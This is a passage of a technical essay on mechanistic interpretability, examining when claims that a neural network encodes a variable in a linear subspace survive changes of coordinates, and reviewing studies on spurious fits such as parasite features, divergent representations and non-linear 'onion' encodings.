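Suppose a swap from the allowed class has an IIA of 0.95, and let φ be a reparameterization. The transported swap gives the same output as the original swap on every pair of inputs, so its IIA is also 0.95. If the transported swap is also in the allowed class, the best score in the new network is at least as high as in the old one.

Now suppose the class of swaps is closed under a group of coordinate changes, meaning that every φ in the group turns every swap in the class into another swap in the class. Then the best score can't fall under φ. It can't rise either, because the group also contains φ⁻¹, which leads back from the new network to the old one. So no change in the group affects whether the claim "some map in the class reaches 0.95" is true.

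To preserve the results of the search, a change of coordinates φ must turn every allowed swap into another allowed swap, but it can turn an allowed alignment map into one that isn't allowed. For example, suppose the alignment maps are rotations and φ doubles every coordinate. The new alignment map has to halve the coordinates before rotating them, so it isn't a rotation. The swap is still orthogonal, because mapping the result back doubles the coordinates again, which cancels the halving.

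Rotations give the orthogonal swaps, which are closed under similarities but not under shears. In the running example, the network adds x and y, so swapping x gives the source's x plus the base's y. After a shear to the coordinates (x + y, y), the network outputs the first coordinate. If the source and base differ by (p, q) in these coordinates, the swap should change the output by p − q. An orthogonal swap along a unit vector (c, s) changes it by c²p + csq. This equals p − q for every p and q only if c² = 1 and cs = −1, which is impossible because c² = 1 makes s zero. Swapping the whole plane changes the output by p, which is also wrong. So some rotation gives an IIA of 1.00 in the original network, but none does after the shear.

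A claim can survive a change of coordinates even if the class of maps isn't closed. For example, when the output was a neuron that fires for x above 4, a different rotation still gave a perfect swap in the sheared coordinates. If the class is closed, we know the claim survives without having to know what the later part of the network does.

If the search may use any invertible linear map, as in the version of DAS that Grant and colleagues use, the allowed swaps are all those with a linear projector, whether orthogonal or oblique. An affine change of coordinates turns each of these swaps into another of the same kind, so the claim still holds after every reparameterization that a transformer can absorb into its weights at the sites in the previous section. If the search may use any bijection, every invertible change of coordinates preserves the class of allowed swaps, and the claim holds even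 after a change from (x, y) to (x, y + x²).

The wider invariance requires the wider class of projectors. Any two projectors whose images have the same dimension are related by an invertible linear map. This map sends a basis of one image to a basis of the other, and does the same for the kernels. So if a class contains one k-dimensional projector and is closed under all invertible linear maps, it contains every k-dimensional projector. Each added projector allows another swap that could match an algorithm the network doesn't use.

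All of this concerns the best score in a class. Gradient descent may not find the best map, and may fall further short of it in one set of coordinates than in another, so two searches can end with different scores even when the class is closed.

### With all bijections, every algorithm fits

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove that the widest class makes the claim empty. Their Theorem 1 has five assumptions.

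1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text and of digital images.
2. At every layer, different inputs produce different activation vectors.
3. At every layer and for every possible answer, some activation vector makes the rest of the network give that answer, with no tie for first place.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron in each layer left over.
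5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, for any algorithm that solves the task, we can choose one bijection per layer so that every interchange intervention between real inputs gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

To construct the alignment map at a single layer, we first give each activation vector that occurs on real inputs a different number in every coordinate. This is possible because only countably many such vectors occur, while there are uncountably many real numbers. Any one coordinate then identifies the input. Next, we replace one coordinate of the base input's vector with the corresponding coordinate from a different source input. The result has one coordinate that identifies the source and others that identify the base, a combination that no real input produces, so we can still choose where the alignment map's inverse sends it. Finally, we compute the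 algorithm's answer for this base and source, and define the inverse to send the combination to an unused activation vector that makes the network give that answer. Such vectors exist by the third assumption, and Sutter and colleagues show that there are uncountably many of them, which is enough for every combination.

We can do this by hand in the running example. Let the alignment map send the base (1, 2) to (1, 1) and the source (3, 5) to (2, 2). Swapping the first coordinate gives (2, 1), which neither input maps to. We can let the inverse send (2, 1) to (0, 5) if the algorithm predicts an output of 5, or to (50, 50) if another algorithm predicts 100. Either choice extends to a bijection of the plane and gives the predicted output.

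The swap succeeds because we wrote the algorithm's answer into the alignment map. The theorem uses almost nothing about the algorithm except its size, the order of its steps and its answers on ordinary inputs. So we can't tell from a perfect score under some bijection which of two algorithms for the same task a network uses.

The assumptions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random real-valued weights satisfies the second with probability 1, ignoring numerical rounding. The third can fail if a model's final layer is so narrow that some tokens can never rank first, but they cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

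### How much flexibility a fit needs

The theorem shows that a suitable bijection exists. To test whether training can find one, Sutter and colleagues returned to the equality task from the original DAS experiments and compared three classes of alignment map. The identity map leaves the coordinates as they are, so the search can only choose which neurons to swap. Orthogonal maps are the rotations and reflections of ordinary DAS. The widest class is reversible residual networks (RevNets), neural networks with an exact inverse.

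The identity map generally did worst. IIA fell substantially at the third layer with orthogonal maps, as it had for Geiger and colleagues, but was close to perfect at all three layers with RevNets. The drop at the third layer therefore depends on which maps the search may use, although it had seemed to reflect where the network stores the two equalities.

RevNets also reached an IIA above 80% (chance is 50%) on networks with random weights, which hadn't learned to compare anything. As training went on, simpler maps gradually reached the same IIA as RevNets.

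In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm the network used because they had trained it to use that one. The task was to decide whether "(A and B) or (B and C)" is true, where A, B and C each state that two inputs are equal. One algorithm first computes "A and B" and "B and C", and another first computes B and "A or C". They always give the same final answer. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the first algorithm's intermediate results in its second layer. In that layer, orthogonal maps gave the first algorithm a perfect IIA and the second only about 0.75. With RevNets, the difference almost disappeared. When they trained a network on the second algorithm instead, that algorithm scored higher with orthogonal maps, while the first scored about 0.65. With RevNets, both had a perfect score.

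RevNets failed on one algorithm for the equality task, which copies the first object unchanged and does all the comparing afterwards. Its IIA stayed near 50% with all three classes of map. The theorem predicts a perfect fit if its assumptions hold, so Sutter and colleagues looked for the reason. Among 1.28 million inputs, they found no two with the same activation vector, which suggests that the second assumption holds. The RevNet's score on its training data didn't exceed 0.55 with all 1.28 million examples, but it passed 0.99 with only 1,000. The RevNet was probably too small to represent the map that the theorem constructs. Limiting the size of the map can therefore rule out some algorithms, but the theory doesn't specify what the limit should be.

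The same pattern appeared in language models. Sutter and colleagues used four Pythia models with between 31 and 410 million parameters. Pythia is a family of open models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The task, indirect object identification, is to continue a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. The experimenters swapped half of the coordinates at the middle layer.

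With RevNets, IIA was near perfect at all four model sizes before any training. The two smallest models never learn the task, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply to them, but the construction explains why a fit is still possible. A model's wrong answers constrain the alignment map only when the base and source have the same activation vector. In every other pair, the swap produces a new combination that the map can send anywhere.

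The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet fitted the algorithm almost perfectly at every checkpoint, even before that step. RevNets with one or two layers reached a perfect fit only later in training. Orthogonal maps came close only once the model was fully trained, and their score roughly followed the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that the simplest class of maps shows what the model has really learned, but they say that they can't justify it formally, and they note that orthogonal maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

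Their main caveat concerns generalization, since the map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting. Building it requires knowing every input and every answer in advance. The test sentences in the Pythia experiments were new, but the names in them could also appear in the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, they could no longer fit the algorithm to the untrained model. On the trained model, RevNets still gave a perfect IIA, and orthogonal maps gave a reasonably high one. So despite the theorem, a high IIA on new names is still somewhat informative, at least for distinguishing a trained model from an untrained one.

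### Linear maps can join two unrelated directions

Restricting the search to linear maps rules out the lookup table in the proof, but *Parasite Features* shows that it doesn't rule out spurious fits. These occur because the search can read along one direction and write along another, which a linear search must be able to do if its result is to stay the same under a shear.

Suppose two coordinates of a language model's activation vector hold the gender and the number of a sentence's subject. Gender is −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine, and number is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The vector for "man" is (−1, −1) and the vector for "woman" is (1, −1). The later layers use only the second coordinate to choose the verb, "is" if it is negative and "are" if it is positive.

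Consider an absurd algorithm that uses a singular verb after a masculine subject and a plural verb after a feminine one. Suppose we swap with the projector P(g, n) = (g, g), which adds the difference in gender to both coordinates. The source "woman" and the base "man" differ by (2, 0), so the swap adds (2, 2) to the base and gives (1, 1). The model continues with "are", as the absurd algorithm predicts. Swapping between two masculine subjects changes nothing. The model gives these results even though it never uses gender to choose a verb, because the swap itself copies the gender difference into the number coordinate.

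Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can produce one whenever one direction separates the inputs into two classes, another steers the output, and the classes are far enough apart compared with the spread inside each class. None of these conditions requires the model to connect the two directions. The swap reads along the separating direction and writes along a mixture of the two. The mixture must contain enough of the steering direction to push any vector across the boundary when base and source belong to different classes, but not so much that differences within a class also push it across. The proof also assumes that the model's ordinary answers agree with the algorithm's, because a swap within a class leaves the answer unchanged.

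Rotations can do this in fewer cases, because they must read and write along the same direction. In the example, the best direction is the diagonal, but the orthogonal swap adds only (1, 1) to the base, which gives (0, 0), on the boundary between "is" and "are". If the model stored gender as −2 and 2 instead, the difference would be (4, 0) and the swap would add (2, 2). The vector for "man", now (−2, −1), would become (0, 1), and the model would continue with "are". Sutter and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for rotations that requires the classes to be this far apart.

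Whether a rotation can find the parasite also depends on the coordinates. Suppose we reparameterize the original model to hold (g, n − g), and the later layers add the two coordinates to recover n. Now "man" is (−1, 0) and "woman" is (1, −2). Replacing the first coordinate of "man" with that of "woman" is an orthogonal swap, and it gives (1, 0). The later layers add these to get 1 and choose "are". So a search restricted to rotations would miss the parasite in the original network but find it in the reparameterized one, even though both give the same output on every input. A transformer can't absorb this change on its residual stream, but it can at a value site.

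### Gender, verbs and carrying the one

Sutter and colleagues tested the absurd algorithm on pythia-1b, a model that handles gender and number correctly. The grammatical subjects were all singular, as in "The woman next to the counter". They swapped activations at the subject's last token and measured how much the swap raised the odds of the verb form that the algorithm predicted.

One experiment compared rotations with a slightly wider class of maps. Each map in this class first rotates the whole activation vector, then applies an invertible linear map to two of the new coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged. In both cases, the intervention swapped one coordinate. Swaps using the wider class strongly controlled the verb across layers, while swaps using rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect.

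In Qwen2-1.5b, the wider class did better than rotations at 26 of 28 layers. Its best score was 2.83, against 2.03 for rotations. The scores are logarithms, so the best rotation made the predicted verb form about 7.6 times as likely relative to the other form. In GPT2-medium, the best scores were nearly the same, 2.53 for rotations and 2.46 for the wider class, but the wider class did much worse at several later layers. The wider class contains every rotation, so its best possible fit to the training pairs is at least as good as that of rotations. Its shortfall in GPT2-medium must come from the training or from poorer generalization to the test pairs.

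This parasite would mislead nobody, because no researcher would propose that gender controls verb number. The second task is more troubling because its algorithm, the school method of addition, is one that researchers could plausibly propose. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, but rotations had failed to locate a carry in it reliably. With "The sum of 27 and 64 is" as the base and 18 + 11 as the source, swapping the carry should change the answer from 91 to 81. The slightly wider class of maps produced the expected answers with high accuracy, and the best results came at layer 20.

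By the usual standard, the search had found the carry. Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to doubt it.

They tested whether the same information could change the answer by amounts that have nothing to do with carrying. For each number n from 1 to 9, they trained a swap that reads whether the source has a carry and moves the answer up or down by n instead of 10. Every swap reached at least 96.6% accuracy. No method of addition has a carry worth 7, so the success with 10 isn't evidence that the model uses the carry in this way.

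They also mapped the plane that the search had found by moving the activation vectors of randomly chosen prompts to points all over it and recording how the answers changed. Prompts with and without a carry formed two separate clusters, but both lay in the region where the answer stays the same. The regions that add or subtract 10 lay to either side, at right angles to the line between the clusters. For subject number in ordinary verb agreement, a feature that the model really uses, each cluster lay inside the region for its own output. Sutter and colleagues treat the right angle as a sign of a parasite. An invertible linear map of the plane can change that angle but would leave each cluster in the same output region, so the clusters' position relative to the output regions is the more reliable sign.

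The third test removed the plane from the activation vectors. If the model took its carry from the plane, it should then have gotten many sums wrong. Accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. So the plane is sufficient to control the answer but apparently not necessary for computing it. This is strong evidence but not proof, because, as Sutter and colleagues point out, language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component. The model might also still have a carry that it encodes non-linearly.

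Testing on new words doesn't expose every parasite. In another task, Llama-3.1-8B judged whether sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" were positive or negative. The search aimed to make the topic control the sentiment, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. On nouns and adjectives that hadn't appeared in training, swaps between the topics still made the predicted label 37 times as likely relative to the other, on average. Testing on separate names had been enough to reject the untrained Pythia model, but here both directions exist in the trained model and work for new words, so the artificial link between them generalizes.

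### Directions that the later network ignores

An earlier dispute concerned a more extreme case, in which the direction that separates the inputs has no effect on the output. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by Sutter and colleagues, summarizes both sides. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov and colleagues combine such a direction with a "dormant" one, which could change the output but doesn't distinguish the inputs. A swap along a direction between the two changes the output as predicted. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the swap relies on directions that have no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a genuine feature need not be perpendicular to those directions, so a swap that involves them isn't automatically unfaithful. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both the original paper and the reply.) According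 to Sutter and colleagues, the reply also argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a swap and depend on the definition of causality.

Two small networks illustrate the disagreement. In both, the later part outputs only the second coordinate, and the experimenter makes an orthogonal swap along the diagonal.

The first network produces the vectors (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Their difference is (2, 0), so the swap adds (1, 1) and the output rises from 0 to 1. All the information came from the first coordinate, which the later part never uses, and the second coordinate never varies on real inputs. Makelov and colleagues object to this pattern.

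The second network produces the activation vectors (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The swap adds (2, 2) and changes the output from −1 to 1, which matches the source's output. The activation vectors lie on the diagonal, though the diagonal isn't perpendicular to the ignored axis here either. A rule against every swap that involves an ignored direction would exclude this one too, which supports the reply.

Repeating the swap with only the second coordinate distinguishes the two networks. In the first network the effect vanishes, because the second coordinate is always 0. In the second, the restricted swap gives the same output as the full one. This check also works after any invertible linear change of coordinates, as long as the experimenter transforms the reading direction to match. The directions don't have to be orthogonal, because changes the swap makes along an ignored direction don't affect the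 output.

The check is inconclusive for a parasite, because the model may use the separating direction for something else. For example, a language model needs the subject's gender to choose between "he" and "she", so the later network doesn't ignore that direction. Sutter and colleagues regard the illusions as a special case of parasite features. They consider a swap unfaithful whenever it joins two causally independent directions, whether or not the network ignores one of them.

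They don't fully formalize "causally independent". They suggest that the two directions qualify if they concern unrelated features of the training data, or if moving along one doesn't shift the boundary that the other controls. Gender and verb number are clearly unrelated, but a carry and the tens digit are not, so the conclusion about addition has to depend on the three tests above.

### Vectors that the network never produces

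Grant and colleagues examine the vectors that swaps create. They call a vector outside the network's natural range a divergent representation, and they count variation along dormant directions as an instance. In the first of the two small networks, for example, the swap produced (0, 1), although the second coordinate is 0 on every real input.

Swapping coordinates almost always produces some divergence. Suppose the activation vectors for one class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its center. Grant and colleagues prove that a swap can land outside any shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also found that, for three common methods, including Boundless DAS, the distance between natural and altered activation vectors was larger than the distance between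 two samples of natural vectors.

Divergence is harmless for many purposes if the later part of the network ignores it. It can be harmful if it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the kind being studied. They constructed a small network with three hidden units that classifies an input as A if the sum of the units is positive. To turn B into A, the experimenter adds the average A vector and subtracts the average B vector. For one of the two B inputs, the answer flips only because of the third unit, which is inactive on every natural input. The experiment would seem to confirm a hypothesis about how the network recognizes A, although no real A activates that unit. The same altered vector can also look harmless in one context and lead to a third answer in another.

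Grant and colleagues train the alignment map with an added penalty meant to reduce divergence. For each swap, they average natural activation vectors that already have the intended combination of variable values, then penalize the distance and angle between the swapped vector and this average. In a Boundless DAS experiment on a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering IIA. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on a version of the penalty alone cut divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, with IIA above 0.99 either way. Alignment maps trained this way also transferred better to classes that weren't used in the search.

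Grant and colleagues warn that less divergence doesn't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways, and a parasite needn't produce any divergence. In the gender example, the swap changed the vector for "man" to (1, 1), exactly the vector for "women". The model produces that vector whenever a sentence is about women, so a test for unnatural vectors would not detect a problem.

The penalty also removes some of the invariance gained by searching a wider class of maps. It combines a Euclidean distance with an angle measured from the origin, and only rotations and reflections preserve both. A search over all invertible linear maps can represent the same swap before and after a shear, but with this penalty it may select different swaps in two networks that compute the same function.

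## Is "encoded in a linear subspace" a claim about the network or about its coordinates?

Rewriting the running example's activations (x, y) as (x, y + x²) leaves its output unchanged for every input, but afterwards no projector reproduces the swap of x. One response is that "x is encoded in a linear subspace" describes only the coordinates. Another is that the claim is about the network, and the rewritten network is a different one because it has to square x before it can use its activations. One could also reject the choice between network and coordinates, on the grounds that the claim is incomplete until it states which changes of coordinates count as rewriting the same network.

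### If only the function counts

A claim about the function a network computes has to hold for every network that computes the same function. The map (x, y + x²) makes the claim about x false without changing the function, so linear encoding isn't a property of the function. A bijection can also make such a claim true where it was false, and Sutter and colleagues proved that this is possible for almost any algorithm that solves the task.

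But hardly any claim about a network's inner workings passes this test. A table that lists the answer to every two-digit sum computes the same function as a network that carries the 1, even though the table has no carry. Researchers run interchange interventions to distinguish between networks that behave alike. So failing the test doesn't show that linear encoding is just an artifact of the coordinates.

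### What a linear readout fixes

A transformer's weights determine more about its internal coordinates than the function it computes does. The changes of coordinates that a transformer can absorb into its weights are all affine, so they turn every subspace swap into another subspace swap. If a transformer stores x in a subspace with a given complement, then after any of these changes it still stores x in a subspace with a corresponding complement. In this sense, the linear encoding is a property of the network rather than of one way of writing down its weights.

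Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) go further in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* and argue that linear reading forces the encoding to be linear. Their theorem applies when a linear part of the network, such as the final readout matrix, can extract a feature's value as a weighted sum of the activation vector's coordinates. According to the theorem, the relevant part of the vector then lies in the same subspace in every context. For instance, the feature "France" should lie in the same subspace whether a text names the country or only mentions the Eiffel Tower.

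The theorem assumes that the feature is linearly readable, so it can't show that features must be linearly readable. In the proof, Saurez and colleagues write the weighted sum as w·h and split h into a relevant piece, which has the same weighted sum as h, and a remainder, which has a weighted sum of zero. This split isn't unique, although they say it is. In the running example, the later part of the network adds the two coordinates, so w = (1, 1), and the relevant piece could lie along the x-axis, the y-axis, the diagonal or many other lines.

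| Line for the relevant piece | How the source (3, 5) splits | Base (1, 2) after the swap | Output x + y | Value of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x-axis | (8, 0) + (−5, 5) | (6, 2) | 8 | 2 |
| y-axis | (0, 8) + (3, −3) | (1, 7) | 8 | 7 |
| Diagonal | (4, 4) + (−1, 1) | (3.5, 4.5) | 8 | 4.5 |

All three lines satisfy the theorem, and all three swaps give the source's output. The swaps differ only in their effect on another component that reads the same activations, such as a neuron that uses y alone. The argument therefore determines the reading direction w and its complement, the set of vectors that w sends to zero, but not which subspace to write into.

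Saurez and colleagues then require the remainder to be perpendicular to the feature's direction. This requirement depends on the dot product and picks out the diagonal here. The perpendicular choice is stable on the residual stream, but that doesn't show that earlier layers write the feature along that line.

Saurez and colleagues also tested whether the type of readout matters. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide modulo 97 and replaced its linear readout with a small non-linear network. This readout reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear classifier trained on the same activations reached about 20%. With some other random seeds, the network arranged its embeddings in a circle, a pattern known from earlier work on modular arithmetic. The linear classifier succeeded in those runs.

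A network can therefore solve the task without a linearly readable answer if its readout permits that. But the non-linear readout also starts with a matrix multiplication, as does every feed-forward layer in a transformer. So a linear first step in each later layer isn't enough to force a linear encoding, because the steps after it can decode the answer. The paper acknowledges a related gap: the theorem may not hold for features that act through queries and keys, which determine where a head attends.

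### Stating the group

Yao and colleagues argue that a claim about a representation is complete only when it specifies four things:

- the object, such as a direction, a subspace or a projector, together with the rule by which it changes when the coordinates change;
- the group of coordinate changes that count as rewriting;
- the procedure that produces the object from the activations;
- the predicate, which is the property that the researcher asserts of the object.

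For every change of coordinates in the group, changing the coordinates and then running the procedure must give the same object as running the procedure first and transforming the result. The predicate must be true in the new coordinates exactly when it was true in the old ones. The group must include every change that the architecture can absorb at the site, though a researcher may choose a larger group.

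In a DAS experiment, the object is a projector, the procedure is the search, and the predicate might be that the best IIA is at least 0.95. This claim meets the minimum on both the residual stream and a value site if the search covers all invertible linear maps, but only on the residual stream if the search is limited to rotations.

Any claim meets the first two requirements if its author makes the group small enough or the predicate weak enough. Yao and colleagues therefore measure a claim's strength by the largest group under which it holds. They also cite a result by Kornblith and others that limits what a large group can show on a small sample. If a network has at least as many dimensions as the experiment has inputs, and its activation vectors are linearly independent, an invertible linear map can take them to those of any other network of the same width whose vectors are also linearly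 independent. Linear readability has the same weakness. With 700 linearly independent activation vectors in the 768 dimensions of BERT-base, for any choice of 700 values there is a direction w that assigns those values to the inputs.

The specification can also change unnoticed partway through a study. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, a 2024 study of how language models refuse requests, Arditi and others estimate a single vector, the difference between two average activations, and use it in two ways. Adding the vector to activations requires a writing direction and a length. Projecting its direction out of activations doesn't depend on its length but requires a complement, for which they use the orthogonal complement. Both interventions work, but together they support the conclusion that one direction controls refusal only if both uses concern the same object. That requires a fixed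 geometry, which the study doesn't state.

One objection is that a deployed model has one particular set of weights, and the angles between its keys are facts about those weights, even if other weights would compute the same function with different angles. Yao and colleagues agree, but reply that such a fact is about the weights and the training procedure that produced them, not the function. Anyone who wants to generalize from it should first show that it recurs across random seeds and training runs.

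This reply seems right, though the angles wouldn't be a property of the function even if they recurred across training runs. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, could favor the same few of many equivalent weight settings in every run. The angles would then be a regular product of training, which may be what a researcher wants to study.

### Which operations count as evidence

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines implementation much like the V-abstraction of the previous section, relative to a class of maps that a researcher may use to find the algorithm in the network. Setting one of the variables a map defines may require a complicated operation on the network's original variables, so the choice of class determines which operations can count as evidence of an implementation.

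They illustrate this with two circuits that apply the equality task from the first DAS experiments to two pairs of bits. One circuit checks whether the bits in each pair are equal, then compares the two results. The other checks only the first pair and computes the final answer directly from all four bits, without using that check. A bijection on the second circuit's values can still recover whether the bits in the second pair are equal, by testing whether the first check agrees with the answer.

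Under this bijection, the second circuit implements the first circuit's algorithm, but the operations this relies on are odd. To set the first check to "equal", the experimenter must set that variable and also rewire the answer to depend only on the second pair.

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept even this as an implementation, because the operations give complete control over the circuit. But they deny that every implementation explains how a system works. A good explanation should predict what the system does with untested inputs, and they expect such predictions only when the operations act on parts that the system itself uses.

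Suppose a network has learned the task on shapes and faces, and stores whether the second pair is equal in some subspace. If a pair of arrows produces the right value in the same subspace, we can use the algorithm to predict how the network will treat arrows. A map built from a list of known inputs gives us no basis for that prediction. On this view, linear maps are partly justified because networks may well use information in linear form, but other systems or tasks could call for other classes of map.

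This differs from requiring invariance. A claim that survives every reparameterization would be a fact about the network, but it can still fail to predict anything new, as the parasite features in the previous section showed.

Geiger and colleagues also remark that nobody has found a causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model. This is limited evidence against such encodings, because most searches have used linear maps. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes an entry that extends DAS with a small neural network, but cautions that such maps are expressive enough to find variables almost anywhere. To establish a non-linear encoding, a researcher needs a specific alternative that succeeds in a case where linear maps fail.

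### Storing a sequence by magnitude

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports such a case in gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one token at a time and keep a single vector as their memory. The task was to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. At the end of the input, the memory vector must hold all the information the network will use to repeat the sequence.

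The experiment used memory vectors of six lengths, from 48 to 1,024, with five training runs for each. Networks with the shortest vectors repeated 95% of test sequences without error, those with vectors of length 64 repeated 97%, and the rest repeated nearly all.

Csordás and colleagues first looked for a separate linear subspace for the token at each position. They trained a rotation, as in ordinary DAS, and also learned which of the rotated coordinates belonged to which position. A swap replaced the components in some positions' subspaces with those from a source sequence, and it counted as a success only if the network produced the whole intended sequence. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighboring tokens. The table gives average success rates for both interventions and, in the last row, for a third.

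| Length of the memory vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per token | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| One subspace per pair of neighbors | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Editing by magnitude | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

At length 256, single tokens are mostly not encoded in a linear subspace but pairs are, so linear encoding depends on the variable as well as the network. At lengths 48 and 64, neither is encoded linearly.

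The small networks instead use the same directions for every position and distinguish positions by scale. In decimal notation, similarly, the single number 3.72 holds the digits 3, 7 and 2, with each place worth a tenth of the one before. To change the second digit from 7 to 4, we add 0.1 × (4 − 7) = −0.3 and get 3.42. No subspace swap can change one digit separately, because in one dimension a swap replaces the whole number or none of it.

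The third intervention applies this idea to the GRUs. It learns a vector for each token and a scale for each position, and the scale can differ between coordinates. To replace a token, it subtracts the old token's vector and adds the new one's, both multiplied by the scale for that position. When Csordás and colleagues removed most of the scale's freedom to vary with position, the success rate at length 64 fell from 87% to 21%.

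The network outputs the token with the largest scale, receives it back as its next input, and removes it from the memory, which exposes the token with the next-largest scale. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. Linear and non-linear classifiers failed to recover the sequence from the memory vector when they had to predict all its tokens at once, but classifiers that removed one token at a time succeeded.

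To control for the possibility that DAS might have been too weak at these sizes, Csordás and colleagues trained equally small networks that didn't receive their own outputs as input. These networks couldn't remove tokens one by one, and DAS found linear subspaces for their tokens. So 64 dimensions are enough for the linear solution, and how the network reads its memory influences which solution it learns.

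The small and large GRUs behave almost identically, so if only the function matters, the difference between them is meaningless. A bijection that gives each position in the onion its own block of coordinates could be cited in support of this view, and Csordás and colleagues construct an approximate one. But that bijection has to remove the tokens one at a time, and a GRU's weights cannot absorb such a procedure. Because its gates act on each coordinate separately, the weights can in general absorb only reorderings and sign flips of the state's coordinates. An affine change of coordinates, by contrast, cannot make a subspace swap work if none worked before.

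Editing by magnitude also worked on the largest networks, which have a separate subspace for each token. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the learned scales can imitate how these networks close off different coordinates at different times. The evidence for the onion in small networks therefore depends on the contrast with linear swaps as well as the success of the edit. Csordás and colleagues didn't test transformers, and a memory that has to be read in order would suit few other tasks.

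### Curved encodings in language models

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* lists the onion as a counterexample to the view that networks encode every concept linearly, along with the circles on which language models place the days of the week. The circles are still compatible with encoding in a linear subspace, though not in a single direction, because each circle lies in a plane. An interchange intervention can swap the activation's whole component in that plane.

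Interventions that follow such curves have worked better than straight-line steering. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer 28 activation vectors for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activations from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

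The model's answer passed through the days in order along the curve, but along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbors and sometimes shifted to unrelated tokens around the midpoint. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the outputs were from the model's natural ones. The score for weekdays was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line, and for questions about people's ages it was 5.21 and 13.49. Following the curve reduced the score by a factor of 2.8 on average across four tasks.

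They also worked backwards from the output, searching for activations that would move it gradually from one answer to the next. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. This is evidence that the curve affects later layers and isn't just a way of summarizing the activations.

This is consistent with the claim that the model encodes the day in a linear subspace. Wurgaft and colleagues reduced the activations to 64 dimensions with a linear method before fitting the curves, so every curve lies in a linear subspace. Suppose a model places the months evenly on a circle, with January at (1, 0), April at (0, 1) and July at (−1, 0). The midpoint between January and July is (0, 0), which is equally far from every month. A subspace swap with July as the source replaces January's coordinates with July's directly, without passing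 through that midpoint. A product map can therefore add or remove curvature within the swapped subspace without affecting the swap.

Curvature becomes a problem when it links two variables. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) studied this by giving Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely match the distribution, so its activations must carry both the mean and the standard deviation. The paper found that the activations trace one curve as the mean changes and another as the standard deviation changes.

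They then steered halfway from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, which should have left the standard deviation at 100. Steering in a straight line brought the predictions to a mean of 500 but made them much too spread out. Steering along the curve kept the standard deviation close to 100.

Linear classifiers trained on the same activations identified which of nine means had produced a list, with 99% accuracy at the last layer. But a classifier trained to separate two neighboring means worked worse on means further from those two. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that how a model encodes the mean differs from how one can read it. The argument from linear readouts has the same gap, because a linear classifier can read the mean accurately even if the model doesn't encode it linearly.

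They also couldn't reconstruct the activations for all combinations of mean and spread by adding the two curves together. If a projector P separated the variables, Ph would depend only on the mean and h − Ph only on the spread. Since h is the sum of these two pieces, the activations would be a sum of one curve for the mean and one for the spread. If they aren't such a sum, no projector separates the two variables completely.

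This is the closest the 2026 experiments come to a non-linear encoding in a pretrained language model, but it isn't yet a counterexample. A subspace swap could still give the right output if later layers ignore the part of the activations that doesn't fit the sum. Sarfati and colleagues steered the activations but didn't swap subspaces. A direct test would search for a subspace that carries the mean, swap it between lists with different spreads, and check whether the predictions combine the source's mean with the base's spread.
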